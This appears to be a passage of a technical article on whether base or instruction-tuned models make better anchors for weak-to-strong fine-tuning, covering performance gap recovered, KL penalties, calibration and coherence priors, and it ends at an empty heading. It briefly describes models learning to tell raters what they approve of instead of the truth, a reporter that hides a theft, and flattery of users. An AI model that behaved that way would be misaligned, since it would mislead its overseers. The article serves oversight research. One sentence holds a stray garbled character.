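# Base models versus instruction-tuned models as the anchor for weak-to-strong fine-tuning

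## Weak labels, strong students and the choice of a reference model

Weak-to-strong fine-tuning trains an AI model on labels from a less capable supervisor. Researchers study it because people may come to rely on AI systems for work that humans cannot check well, such as judging whether a very long program is safe to run. Human labels for such work will contain mistakes, and a model that fits the labels closely enough will learn the mistakes too.

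One remedy is to keep the student close to a reference model, or anchor, that never trained on the weak labels. The anchor can be a base model, which has only learned to predict text, or an instruction-tuned model, which developers have also trained to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. Which of the two makes the better anchor is an open question, and the answer depends partly on what the anchor is for.

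### Supervisor, student and ceiling

The standard experiment comes from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small language model in the place of the human supervisor, so that they could check the results against known answers. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on true labels for some task, such as deciding whether an answer to a science question is correct. This model is the weak supervisor. Run it on examples that it did not train on, and keep its predictions as the weak labels.
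2. Fine-tune a much larger model on the weak labels alone. This is the strong student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on the true labels. This is the ceiling, an estimate of what the larger model could do with perfect supervision.

In the text-classification tasks, a weak label is the probability the supervisor assigns to a statement, such as 0.8 for "this answer is correct". The ceiling comes from training on the true labels, which nobody would have in a real application, so it is used only for measurement.

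Burns and colleagues summarise the outcome as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Each term is a score on test examples with true labels. PGR is 0 when the student only matches its supervisor and 1 when it matches the ceiling. In one of their side experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier, and the student was a simple classifier on top of DINO, a vision model trained on unlabeled images. AlexNet scored 56.6%, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%. The student closed 7.6 of the 18.3 points between supervisor and ceiling, so its PGR was about 0.42.

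PGR is unreliable when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) report PGRs of 1,537.5% and −1,315.4% for models trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. Values this extreme can only arise when the supervisor and ceiling have nearly the same accuracy, and the raw accuracies are then more informative.

### Why a student might copy its supervisor

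Suppose the supervisor puts probability *q* on a statement being true and the student puts *p* on it. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *p* = *q*. The loss doesn't depend on whether the statement is actually true, so if the supervisor puts 0.8 on a falsehood, the student minimizes its loss on that example by doing the same. Burns and colleagues accept that, with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. Any improvement on the supervisor has to come from what the student brings to the task and from stopping training before the imitation is complete.

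EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with open models, explains this in Bayesian terms. The weak labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth. Training on more labels moves the student toward the supervisor's rules, and an anchor counters this by giving the prior more weight.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), raised the worry about imitation before these experiments. It describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond by predicting what a security camera will show after each possible plan. People train an add-on, the "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using labels from people who watch the video. Training could produce a "direct translator", which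 answers according to the system's own model of events, or a "human simulator", which answers according to what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers whenever the labellers are right, so correct labels cannot distinguish them. But if a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera to hide the theft, the direct translator reports the theft while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the labellers make mistakes during training, the human simulator fits the labels better because it makes the same mistakes.

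ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A student that predicts its weak supervisor has the same fault as the human simulator, except that it imitates a small model instead of a person. When the supervisor is a person, the student learns evaluator-pleasing beliefs, which means it predicts what a human judge would approve of rather than what is true when the two differ.

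### The models that a training pipeline leaves behind

Developers usually take an anchor from an existing training pipeline, using a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) describe the common pipeline as pretraining, then supervised instruction tuning, then preference tuning, often with mid-training and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks added. Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI and its partners, is a good example because its developers released the checkpoints from every stage.

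| Stage | What the model trains on | Model left behind | Name in Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text | Pretraining checkpoint | Intermediate checkpoints |
| Mid-training | The same objective on a smaller, selected mix | Base model | Base |
| Supervised instruction tuning | Example prompts with good responses | SFT checkpoint | Think-SFT, Instruct-SFT |
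| Preference tuning | Pairs of responses, one marked as better | Preference-tuned checkpoint | Think-DPO, Instruct-DPO |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | The model's own attempts, scored largely by automatic checks | Chat model | Think, Instruct |

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) pretrained their base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-trained it on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then trained it further on long documents. They deliberately included some instruction data and worked reasoning in the mid-training mix, so even this base model has been trained on instructions.

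Preference tuning comes in two main forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score well with the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. A model can also do the judging, as a GPT model did for some of the pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks relies on a program instead of a judge's preferences, for example to test whether a sum is right or whether code runs.

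Real model families do not always go through the training stages in the table's order. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) point out in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the Olmo 3 Instruct line starts its instruction tuning from Think-SFT rather than the base model. Another line, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, skipping instruction tuning and preference training. It is a possible anchor that has practiced solving problems but has not been trained on approval.

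### Four roles for an anchor

The reference model's simplest role is to supply the starting weights. A short fine-tuning run with small steps ends close to the checkpoint where it began. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why the starting point matters. In its model, pretraining places the student inside a region around the true solution where the loss surface slopes toward that solution, apart from a limited bias that the weak supervisor adds. From there the student can finish closer to the true solution than its supervisor did, provided (among other conditions) that φ ≤ μ√((1 − τ)/2), where φ bounds the supervisor's bias, μ measures how sharply the surface curves, and τ marks the edge of the region. Sharper curvature therefore allows a more biased supervisor. The guarantee does not cover a student that starts outside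 the region.

An anchor can also stay present throughout training, as the target of a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the student gives the possible outputs probabilities *p* and the anchor gives them *r*, the divergence is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*r*), and the full loss becomes:

loss on the weak labels + β × KL(student ‖ anchor)

If the anchor assigns a probability of 0.6 to "yes" on a yes-or-no question, a student at 0.7 has a divergence of about 0.02, using natural logarithms, and a student at 0.9 has one of about 0.23. The second student is three times as far from the anchor, but its divergence is roughly ten times as large. A student can therefore make small corrections with little penalty, but needs strong support from the labels to move far from the anchor.

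The weight β is hard to set. According to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student drifts into outputs where the training signal is mostly noise if the penalty is too weak, and cannot follow the teacher if it is too strong. The best value differed between teacher-student pairs. The weight also varies in ordinary post-training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives a coefficient of 0.1, while the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 Think uses no KL penalty, according to Karouzos and colleagues.

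Le and colleagues use a method closely related to the KL penalty, which keeps the student's internal activations, rather than its output probabilities, near those of a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint. They call that copy "pretrained", but in their Llama experiments it is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model. Readers therefore can't tell from that word alone whether an experiment's anchor was a base model or an instruction-tuned one.

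Weight interpolation uses the anchor after training. The developer takes a weighted average of the two models' parameters, (1 − λ) × student + λ × anchor, with λ between 0 (the student as trained) and 1 (the anchor). This takes almost no compute, and the developer can adjust the anchor's influence afterwards. The two models must have the same architecture, and in practice they should descend from a common checkpoint, or the average may be useless.

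An anchor can also supply extra training labels. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a method for this that AI agents devised while working on the weak-to-strong problem. A frozen base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, compares two responses under several prompt wordings and in both orders, and its average preference becomes a prior. A small statistical model estimates how often the weak supervisor errs on similar examples, and Bayes' rule combines this estimate with the prior to produce a new label for the student. Where the supervisor seems unreliable, the new label falls back on the prior. The "confidence loss" of Burns and colleagues is similar, but its extra labels come from the student's own current predictions, so the reference changes during training.

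One model need not fill all these roles, and a checkpoint that does well in one may do badly in another. A student can start from an SFT checkpoint, so that it answers in the expected format, while a KL penalty keeps it close to the base model. The drawback is that the penalty pulls the student toward the base model from the outset, whereas it would be zero at the first step if the student started from the base model. This pull affects the student's format and manner as well as the substance of its answers.

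### Base models in the founding experiment

Burns and colleagues used only base models from the GPT-4 family as supervisors and students, spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. For the classification tasks, they replaced each model's output layer with a two-output layer, so the student never had to interpret a request or phrase a reply. The students usually beat their supervisors, but the main experiments did not include students that started from a chat model.

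Burns and colleagues also name two disanalogies, ways in which their setup may be easier than the future problem it stands for. One is imitation saliency. A concept is salient to a model when the model's internal features already represent it clearly, so that fine-tuning finds it quickly. Their students had no particular reason to have learned the errors a small language model makes. A future model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, and imitating a person's answers may then be the easiest pattern for fine-tuning to pick up. This complicates the choice of anchor, because a base model has had no training to please a judge, but it has learned to predict what people write and may already have the features for imitating a human supervisor.

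The other disanalogy is pretraining leakage. The students were pretrained on human text that very likely contained many of the test questions in some form, including simple science questions, so the weak labels may only have had to draw out answers that people had already written down. Knowledge beyond the human level would not appear in that text and could be harder to draw out. The AlexNet experiment was a partial check on this, since DINO was pretrained without class labels and the student still outperformed its supervisor. That is encouraging, but it concerns image recognition. An anchor's good score on a familiar benchmark may still overstate how much it would help on questions that nobody has answered in print.

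### The case for each candidate

The case for the base model is that nobody has rewarded it for approval. If preference tuning creates evaluator-pleasing beliefs, a base model predates them, and its errors should overlap less with those of a human supervisor. Pretraining also penalises a model when its probabilities don't match how often each continuation occurs, so there is reason to expect good calibration, with answers given at 70% right about 70% of the time. Base models also give more varied responses. When Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt, the Olmo 3 base model produced the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct responses, compared with about 1.8 for the finished models. A KL penalty toward a narrow distribution discourages the student from returning to an answer that the anchor has dropped. When users asked for personal advice in tests by Yang and colleagues, base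 models also flattered them less than the finished versions did.

The argument for the SFT checkpoint is that it answers the question as asked without having gone through preference tuning. A base model's next-word probabilities depend both on how likely an answer is to be right and on what sort of document the text seems to come from. Fine-tuning on instruction examples removes much of that ambiguity. The choice has precedent in reward modelling, where, as Burns and colleagues note, developers normally start from a model already fine-tuned on demonstrations. Their own students did better on the reward-modelling task after becoming familiar with it through extra text-prediction training on the relevant conversations, without the human rankings.

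A chat model is more reliable than a base model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Karouzos and colleagues measured 93% accuracy on a single attempt for Olmo 3 Think and 56% for the base model, although both solved at least 94% of the problems within 16 attempts. An anchor that is right more often pulls the student toward correct answers more often. Part of that reliability comes from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which rewards correct answers. Yang and colleagues also found that post-trained models were less likely than base models to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. A chat model is also easier to question. When Wen and colleagues tried their label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, the base model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct the labels, though they suspect the problem was how they had asked for them. Some chat models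 also have no released base model, and Ettinger and colleagues give Qwen 3 32B as an example.

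## Theory: how a reference model's errors pass to the student

If a student can set its answer to each question separately and trains until its loss stops falling, its final answer depends only on the weak label and the anchor's probability. We can then use simple algebra to calculate how much of the anchor's error reaches the student. Real students are less flexible, because changing one answer changes others too, but this simple case is enough to show a difference between base and instruction-tuned anchors.

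### Averaging the weak label and the anchor

For a yes-or-no question, let *q* be the weak supervisor's probability of "yes", *r* the anchor's and *p* the student's. The loss gives the weak label a weight of 1 − λ and the anchor a weight of λ. (A penalty weight of β on the anchor, with a weight of 1 on the labels, corresponds to λ = β/(1 + β).)

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, so the loss has two versions. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) compare them for the weak-label term in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*. Forward KL, KL(target ‖ student), penalises the student for giving low probability to outputs that are likely under the target. Reverse KL, KL(student ‖ target), penalises the student for giving high probability to outputs that are unlikely under the target.

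With forward KL on both terms, the loss reduces to ordinary cross-entropy against a blend of the weak label and the anchor's probability, so the minimum is

*p* = (1 − λ)*q* + λ*r*

With reverse KL on both terms, setting the derivative to zero gives an average of log-odds instead, where logit *x* = log(*x*/(1 − *x*)):

logit *p* = (1 − λ) logit *q* + λ logit *r*

The usual loss for an anchored student combines cross-entropy on the labels (a forward loss) with a reverse KL penalty toward the anchor. Its minimizer has no simple formula but is easy to compute numerically.

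Take a true claim to which the weak supervisor gives a probability of only 0.2. Suppose a base anchor gives it 0.7 and a chat anchor gives it 0.3. With λ = 0.75, the student ends up here:

| Loss | Base anchor (0.7) | Chat anchor (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL on both terms | 0.575 | 0.275 |
| Reverse KL on both terms | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Cross-entropy on the label, reverse KL to the anchor | 0.58 | 0.27 |

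With the base anchor, the student ends up on the correct side of 0.5 if λ is above 0.6 under forward KL or 0.62 under reverse KL. The student stays below 0.5 for every λ with the chat anchor, because it always falls between the weak label and the anchor, which are both below 0.5.

The direction of the KL matters much more when the anchor is very confident. If the anchor assigns the claim a probability of 0.99 and λ is 0.5, the student ends at about 0.60 under forward KL and 0.83 under reverse KL. Increasing the anchor's probability to 0.999 barely changes the forward result but raises the reverse result to 0.94. Log-odds have no upper limit, so under reverse KL a sufficiently confident anchor can outweigh any weak label.

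The log-odds formula resembles a Bayesian update in which the weak label multiplies the odds that the anchor supplies. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), a LessWrong post, similarly proposes treating a weak model's labels as "virtual evidence" that shifts the odds of a claim without settling it. The post adds that the weak model's total influence needs a limit, because otherwise a steady stream of labels still leads the student to imitate the weak model, only more slowly. A KL penalty on every training example provides such a limit, because λ stays the same however many labels arrive. An anchor that only supplies the starting weights doesn't limit the weak model's influence, and long training can erase the anchor's own.

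### Shared errors can matter more than accuracy

Let *t* be 1 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false. Under forward KL, the student's error is *p* − *t* = (1 − λ)(*q* − *t*) + λ(*r* − *t*). Squaring this and averaging over many questions gives

student's error = (1 − λ)²*V* + λ²*A* + 2λ(1 − λ)*C*

Here *V* is the supervisor's mean squared error, *A* is the anchor's, and *C* is the average product of their errors. *C* is large when both are badly wrong on the same questions.

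In an invented example, the supervisor's error is 0.20. A base anchor has an error of 0.16 and *C* = 0.05. A chat anchor has a lower error, 0.14, but shares more of the supervisor's mistakes, so *C* = 0.13. With the best λ for each, the student's error is about 0.113 with the base anchor and 0.139 with the chat anchor. The less accurate anchor produces the better student here, so benchmark scores alone aren't enough to choose an anchor.

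### Approval counted twice

How far a chat anchor shares the supervisor's errors depends on what preference tuning did to it. RLHF looks for the model π that maximises the average reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), where π_ref is the reference model for that tuning run, usually the SFT checkpoint. The optimum is

π(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) × exp(reward(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *y* is a response and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check this, call the right-hand side π\*. The objective then equals β log *Z* − β × KL(π ‖ π\*), and it is largest when the divergence is zero, which means π = π\*. DPO aims at the same optimum.

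For a yes-or-no answer, the formula adds the difference in reward, divided by β, to the reference model's log-odds. Developers usually fit a reward model so that the difference in reward between two responses equals the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. Now suppose that the rater's opinion of the claim is also the source of the weak label *q*. The difference in reward is then logit *q*, and, if supervised instruction tuning left the base model's probability unchanged,

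logit *r*(chat) = logit *r*(base) + (logit *q*)/β

Putting this into the reverse-KL formula gives a student with

logit *p* = (1 − λ + λ/β) logit *q* + λ logit *r*(base)

With a base anchor, the evaluator's opinion has a weight of 1 − λ in the student, so strengthening the anchor reduces it. A chat anchor乐adds the same opinion a second time, on top of the weak label. In the worked case, the drop from 0.7 to 0.3 corresponds to a β of about 0.82. At λ = 0.75, the opinion's weight is then 0.25 with the base anchor and about 1.17 with the chat anchor. Whenever β is below 1, strengthening a chat anchor of this kind increases the weight of the evaluator's opinion in the student.

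Double counting applies to the evaluator's correct judgments as well as the mistaken ones, so it does harm only on questions where the evaluator is wrong. The harm also requires the reward and the weak labels to contain the same mistakes. If the people who supplied the approval have different blind spots from the weak supervisor, the chat anchor adds information that the weak labels lack and may well help. In experiments, the weak supervisor is usually a small model, whose mistakes need not resemble a human rater's, so the results could miss most of the double counting that would appear if people supplied both the approval and the weak labels.

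### False beliefs copied from web text

The same numbers can also describe a false claim, such as the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains. The base model gives it a probability of 0.7 because many documents repeat it. Raters who looked it up marked down answers that affirmed it, so the chat model gives it 0.3. The weak label of 0.2 is now roughly right. At λ = 0.75, forward KL takes the student to 0.575 with the base anchor and 0.275 with the chat anchor, so only the chat anchor leaves the student on the correct side of 0.5.

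With a base anchor, the student can also get the same error from both the anchor and the weak supervisor, because a supervisor trained on similar web text may have learned the same myth. If the supervisor gives the myth a probability of 0.8, the student ends at 0.725 with the base anchor and 0.425 with the chat anchor.

Preference tuning under the RLHF formula starts from the reference model's odds, so a chat model keeps such a false belief unless the reward against it is large enough. Lowering a claim's probability from 0.7 to below 0.5 takes a reward difference of more than 0.85β. If the raters share the belief, the reward strengthens it.

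Training for raters' approval improves an anchor on questions where raters are more accurate than the average document, and damages it where they aren't. Raters are less likely to have this advantage on the hard-to-check questions that weak-to-strong fine-tuning is meant for. This favours the base model, though only modestly, because its training text may contain nothing correct about those questions either.

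### What an overconfident anchor does

Preference tuning can also change how confident an anchor is. Suppose the reference model is evenly split between two answers and 60% of raters prefer one of them. The difference in reward is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 0.1, a model tuned to the RLHF optimum gives the preferred answer a probability of 98%.

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) attribute the poor calibration they measured after preference tuning to preference collapse, in which the tuned model favours the winning response more strongly than people do. They argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one option whether or not that option is correct.

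Sharpening adds no information to the anchor, but it can still make the student wrong. For example, if the weak label gives a true claim a probability of 0.8, the anchor gives it 0.3, and λ = 0.5, reverse KL averages log-odds of 1.39 and −0.85, and the student ends at about 0.57, on the correct side of 0.5. Multiplying the anchor's log-odds by 2.5 lowers them to −2.12, a probability of about 0.11, and the student then ends at about 0.41, on the wrong side.

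Sharpening the anchor acts like raising λ. The label's weight stays at 0.5 while the anchor's rises to 1.25, the same ratio as λ = 0.71 with the original anchor. Forward KL limits the damage when the anchor is wrong. The student falls from 0.55 to 0.45, and it could not fall below 0.4 even if the anchor were certain of the wrong answer. Sharpening helps when the anchor is right. With a weak label of 0.2 and an anchor at 0.7, it raises the student from 0.43 to 0.59 under reverse KL.

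If an anchor's log-odds were 2.5 times too large on every question, a developer who knew this could divide them by 2.5 to recover the original log-odds. Preference collapse is harder to undo because its size depends on how raters felt about each kind of answer, so one correction factor will not fit every question.

### The best prior, according to a theorem

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, prove a result about which reference model to choose. They study a learner that must answer a whole set of questions but has seen the correct answers to only *N* randomly chosen ones. It picks the set of answers *S* that maximises

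accuracy on the *N* labelled questions − √[(−2 log₂ *P*(*S*) + log₂ *e* + log₂(1/δ)) / 2*N*]

*P* is the reference model, which Qiu and colleagues call the prior, and *P*(*S*) is the probability that it gives to all the answers together. δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Writing down the answers in a code based on the prior takes −log₂ *P*(*S*) bits, so the penalty favours answers that are easy to predict from one another. They call this property coherence.

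Their Theorem 5.5 gives a lower bound on the learner's accuracy. Leaving out terms that vanish and writing *L* for log₂(1/δ), the bound is

accuracy ≥ average accuracy under *Q* − √(2*L*/*N*) − √(2/(*NL*)) × (H[*Q*] + KL[*Q* ‖ *P*])

*Q* can be any distribution over sets of answers, and H[*Q*] is its entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. (H has opposite signs in the theorem's statement and its proof. The version here follows the proof, but the choice of prior is the same either way because H does not depend on *P*.) If *Q* is the distribution that generated the correct answers, the bound is highest when KL[*Q* ‖ *P*] is lowest, so the best prior is the one closest to *Q* in KL.

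The guarantee holds only when *L* is much larger than the number of bits needed to encode the answers, so δ must be extremely small. The bound is also useless unless *N* exceeds 2*L*, so the labelled examples must far outnumber those bits. Qiu and colleagues caution that the prior with the best lower bound may not do best in a typical case. They have not compared their penalty with others, and they list KL divergence to a reference policy, the usual anchor in weak-to-strong fine-tuning, as a comparison still to be run.

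### From the theorem to "use the pretrained model"

Qiu and colleagues recommend a pretrained model as the prior because they consider it the best available approximation to the data-generating distribution. But the theorem assumes that this distribution produces correct answers. Pretraining approximates the distribution of text people write, which matches the one in the theorem only to the extent that what people write is true.

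In the worked example, when the claim is true, the base model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 and needs −log₂ 0.7, or 0.51 bits, to encode it, while the chat model gives it 0.3 and needs 1.74 bits. When the claim is a myth, the figures swap, and the chat model is the better prior by the theorem's measure. The measure also penalises overconfidence heavily, so an anchor that sharpening has pushed to 0.11 on a true claim needs 3.2 bits. On this reading, the better prior under the theorem is whichever model gives the correct answers more probability, which has to be measured.

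A defender of the base model could reply that the theorem concerns the joint probability of all the answers, and a myth that is popular on its own may fit badly with everything else people write. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which mayonnaise on both burgers and fries has a probability of 0.3, while each rival pair of sauces has 0.175. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the most probable pair, even though mayonnaise is not the most probable sauce for either food.

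Some evidence also comes from mathematics. GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to groups of about five related problems, and a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored them. The deceptive solutions got higher probabilities when scored one at a time, but the honest solutions in a group raised one another's probability more than the deceptive ones did. However, GPT-5 was told to write the deceptive solutions, and a model's natural errors may be more consistent.

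Coherent answers can still be false. Qiu and colleagues require that the correct set of answers take fewer bits than the average set drawn from the prior, and they accept that the learner may otherwise settle on answers that are coherent but false. In one of their demonstrations, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly revised its answers to 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions to fit one another. The scientific answers drifted into the emotional style, until photosynthesis became "a sacred invitation". They describe the set-up as lightly cherry-picked, and it measured style rather than correctness, but it shows that answers can become more alike without becoming more accurate.

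An anchor can restrain this drift. When Qiu and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct revise its own answers to school mathematics problems, early runs sometimes collapsed into a narrow range of poor answers. They then used the original instruction-tuned model as an anchor, drawing each new answer from an equal mixture of its distribution and the current model's, which is the forward-KL average with λ = 0.5. Collapse became less common, and average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds.

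### Which priors Qiu and colleagues compared

Qiu and colleagues tested three types of Qwen3 model as priors: a base model, a chat model tuned with RLHF for helpfulness and safety, and a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. They did not include an SFT checkpoint.

Qiu and colleagues took eight other models' answers to open-ended research questions and calculated how coherent the answers were under each prior. They then correlated these scores with the eight models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses. Small base, reasoning and chat priors did about equally well. As the priors grew, the correlation improved fastest for base models, then reasoning models, then chat models. They conclude that preference tuning weakens the link between coherence and accuracy and that reasoning training restores it.

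The order favors base anchors, but the evidence is weak. With eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. LMArena ratings also measure what people prefer, so they are a poor test of whether approval distorts a prior. If chat models had only absorbed human preferences, their scores should have correlated with the ratings more strongly than the base models' scores did. Preference collapse might explain why they did not, since a narrow distribution gives low probability to good answers that are worded differently. The comparison also involved no student, so it does not show how any of these priors would perform as an anchor in fine-tuning.

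### Students that cannot set each answer separately

A real student changes its answers by adjusting weights that many answers share, so it also depends on the internal features that it inherits from its starting checkpoint. Yao and colleagues prove that a student restricted in this way need not copy its supervisor, even without an anchor penalty. They freeze the pretrained features and train only a final layer on the weak labels, using reverse KL. If some final layer could produce the true answers, and the functions available to the student form a convex set (any blend of two of them is also available), then

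KL(truth ‖ student) ≤ KL(truth ‖ supervisor) − KL(student ‖ supervisor)

The student outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. If no final layer can reproduce the truth exactly, this guarantee weakens as the error of the best possible final layer grows. An anchor's features therefore matter more in this role than its default answers. A chat model that flatters users could still be a good starting point if its features represent the truth as clearly as the base model's do.

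Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use linear regression to show when a penalty lets a student beat its teacher. Their ordinary penalty shrinks all of the student's coefficients toward zero, so it acts as an anchor that contains no information about the task. A student with this penalty can beat its teacher only if the teacher's own penalty was below its best value, so that the teacher fitted noise. A student whose penalty shrinks some coefficients more than others can beat even a well-tuned teacher if the pattern of shrinkage suits the task, and Moniri and Hassani suggest that better pretraining could supply such a pattern. In a separate analysis of small neural networks, they show that a student can learn an easy, task-specific part of a problem from its teacher while keeping a harder part that it learned in pretraining.

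*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* examines how much pretraining a student needs for weak-to-strong fine-tuning to work. Its data are random vectors that vary most along one hidden direction, and the correct answer depends on a second direction, the target. The paper models pretraining as principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, and the student starts from that direction. A student that starts from a random direction learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. If the hidden direction is close enough to the target, the pretrained student starts where weak labels can guide it. Its squared distance from the target is then at most a weighted average of a starting value and a floor, with more weight on the floor as training continues. The floor contains the term 2φ²/μ², where φ is the bound on the supervisor's bias, so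 doubling φ quadruples that term.

The proof guarantees success only if the student starts within a small angle of the target. That angle ranges from 0.6 to 6.1 degrees for the three functions the paper works through, although in simulations students succeeded from as far as about 50 degrees away. The proof would apply to any checkpoint close enough to the target, including an instruction-tuned one that had moved closer than its base model.

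The paper's experiments on language models used 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Each student was a checkpoint with its features frozen and a linear layer trained on weak labels from models of about a billion parameters. Its task was to predict which responses people or an AI judge had marked as more helpful or less harmful. Students from the earliest checkpoints (the first 15 or so for Pythia) did no better than their supervisors, but later ones did, until performance levelled off and fluctuated. A simple linear classifier trained on a checkpoint's features predicted the student's success better than the checkpoint's pretraining loss did, and for Pythia on the harmlessness data it accounted for about 90% of the variation.

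This is good evidence that a student needs substantial pretraining, but base and chat models have both had that. Also, the correct answers in these tests were preference judgments, so a student that learned to predict approval would have scored just as well as one that learned what was actually helpful or harmless.

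## Calibration measured before and after instruction and preference tuning

Instruction and preference tuning can make a model more confident in an answer it already gave, or change the answer. The difference matters for an anchor because scaling down its confidence can undo only the first change. Most calibration studies measure only confidence, though some also contain evidence of changed answers.

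### Expected calibration error

Researchers usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are correct:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

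| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 20 | 55% | 55% | 0.2 × 0 = 0 |
| 70–80% | 30 | 75% | 60% | 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 95% | 80% | 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.12, all of it from overconfidence. ECE depends partly on where the bins begin and end, so values from different papers are only roughly comparable.

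A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. The model in the table is right 69 times out of 100, and its ECE would be zero if it gave every answer a confidence of 69%. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model to minimise ECE alone, it drifted toward random guessing among four options, with 25% accuracy and an ECE near zero.

Some studies therefore add the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). Others report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The AUC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that inflating every confidence by the same amount leaves the AUC unchanged.

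### Log loss and reward pull in different directions

Suppose a model answers a set of two-option questions, assigns 70% probability to its preferred answer each time, and is right on 60% of them. Its average log loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% reduces the loss to about 0.673, so training on log loss favours the lower confidence.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) generalize this argument in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They prove that a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no remapping of that confidence would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn, an assumption with only partial theoretical support. Remapping confidence should be easy when the model can estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each answer.

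Training for reward has a different optimum. Suppose the same model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it gives its preferred answer, which has a 0.6 chance of being correct, with probability *p*, and otherwise gives the answer with a 0.4 chance, its expected reward is 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.2*p*. This is highest at *p* = 1, so the reward-maximising model always gives the same answer, even though the evidence for it is weak. A KL penalty limits this sharpening but is not designed to produce calibration.

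The argument that log loss produces calibration applies only to text like the training data. An answer counts as correct if it matches that text, so a well-calibrated base model can still assign too high a probability to popular myths. Supervised instruction tuning also uses log loss, so Nakkiran and colleagues expect the tuned model to be calibrated too, but only on text like its training examples.

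Their experiments fit the theory well. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and other families, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. For each question they sampled 50 responses, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters, while instruction-tuned models were often overconfident.

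Step-by-step reasoning made base models poorly calibrated on mathematics. On school-level problems, the most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a weak plurality of the 50 samples, so the models were underconfident. This agrees with the theory, since a model that has to work out an answer can't predict it beforehand.

Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three models from the same Mistral-7B lineage. The base model and the SFT checkpoint were better calibrated than the DPO-tuned model, which was badly miscalibrated. This comparison favours the SFT checkpoint over the DPO-tuned model as an anchor.

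### Early comparisons, 2022 to 2024

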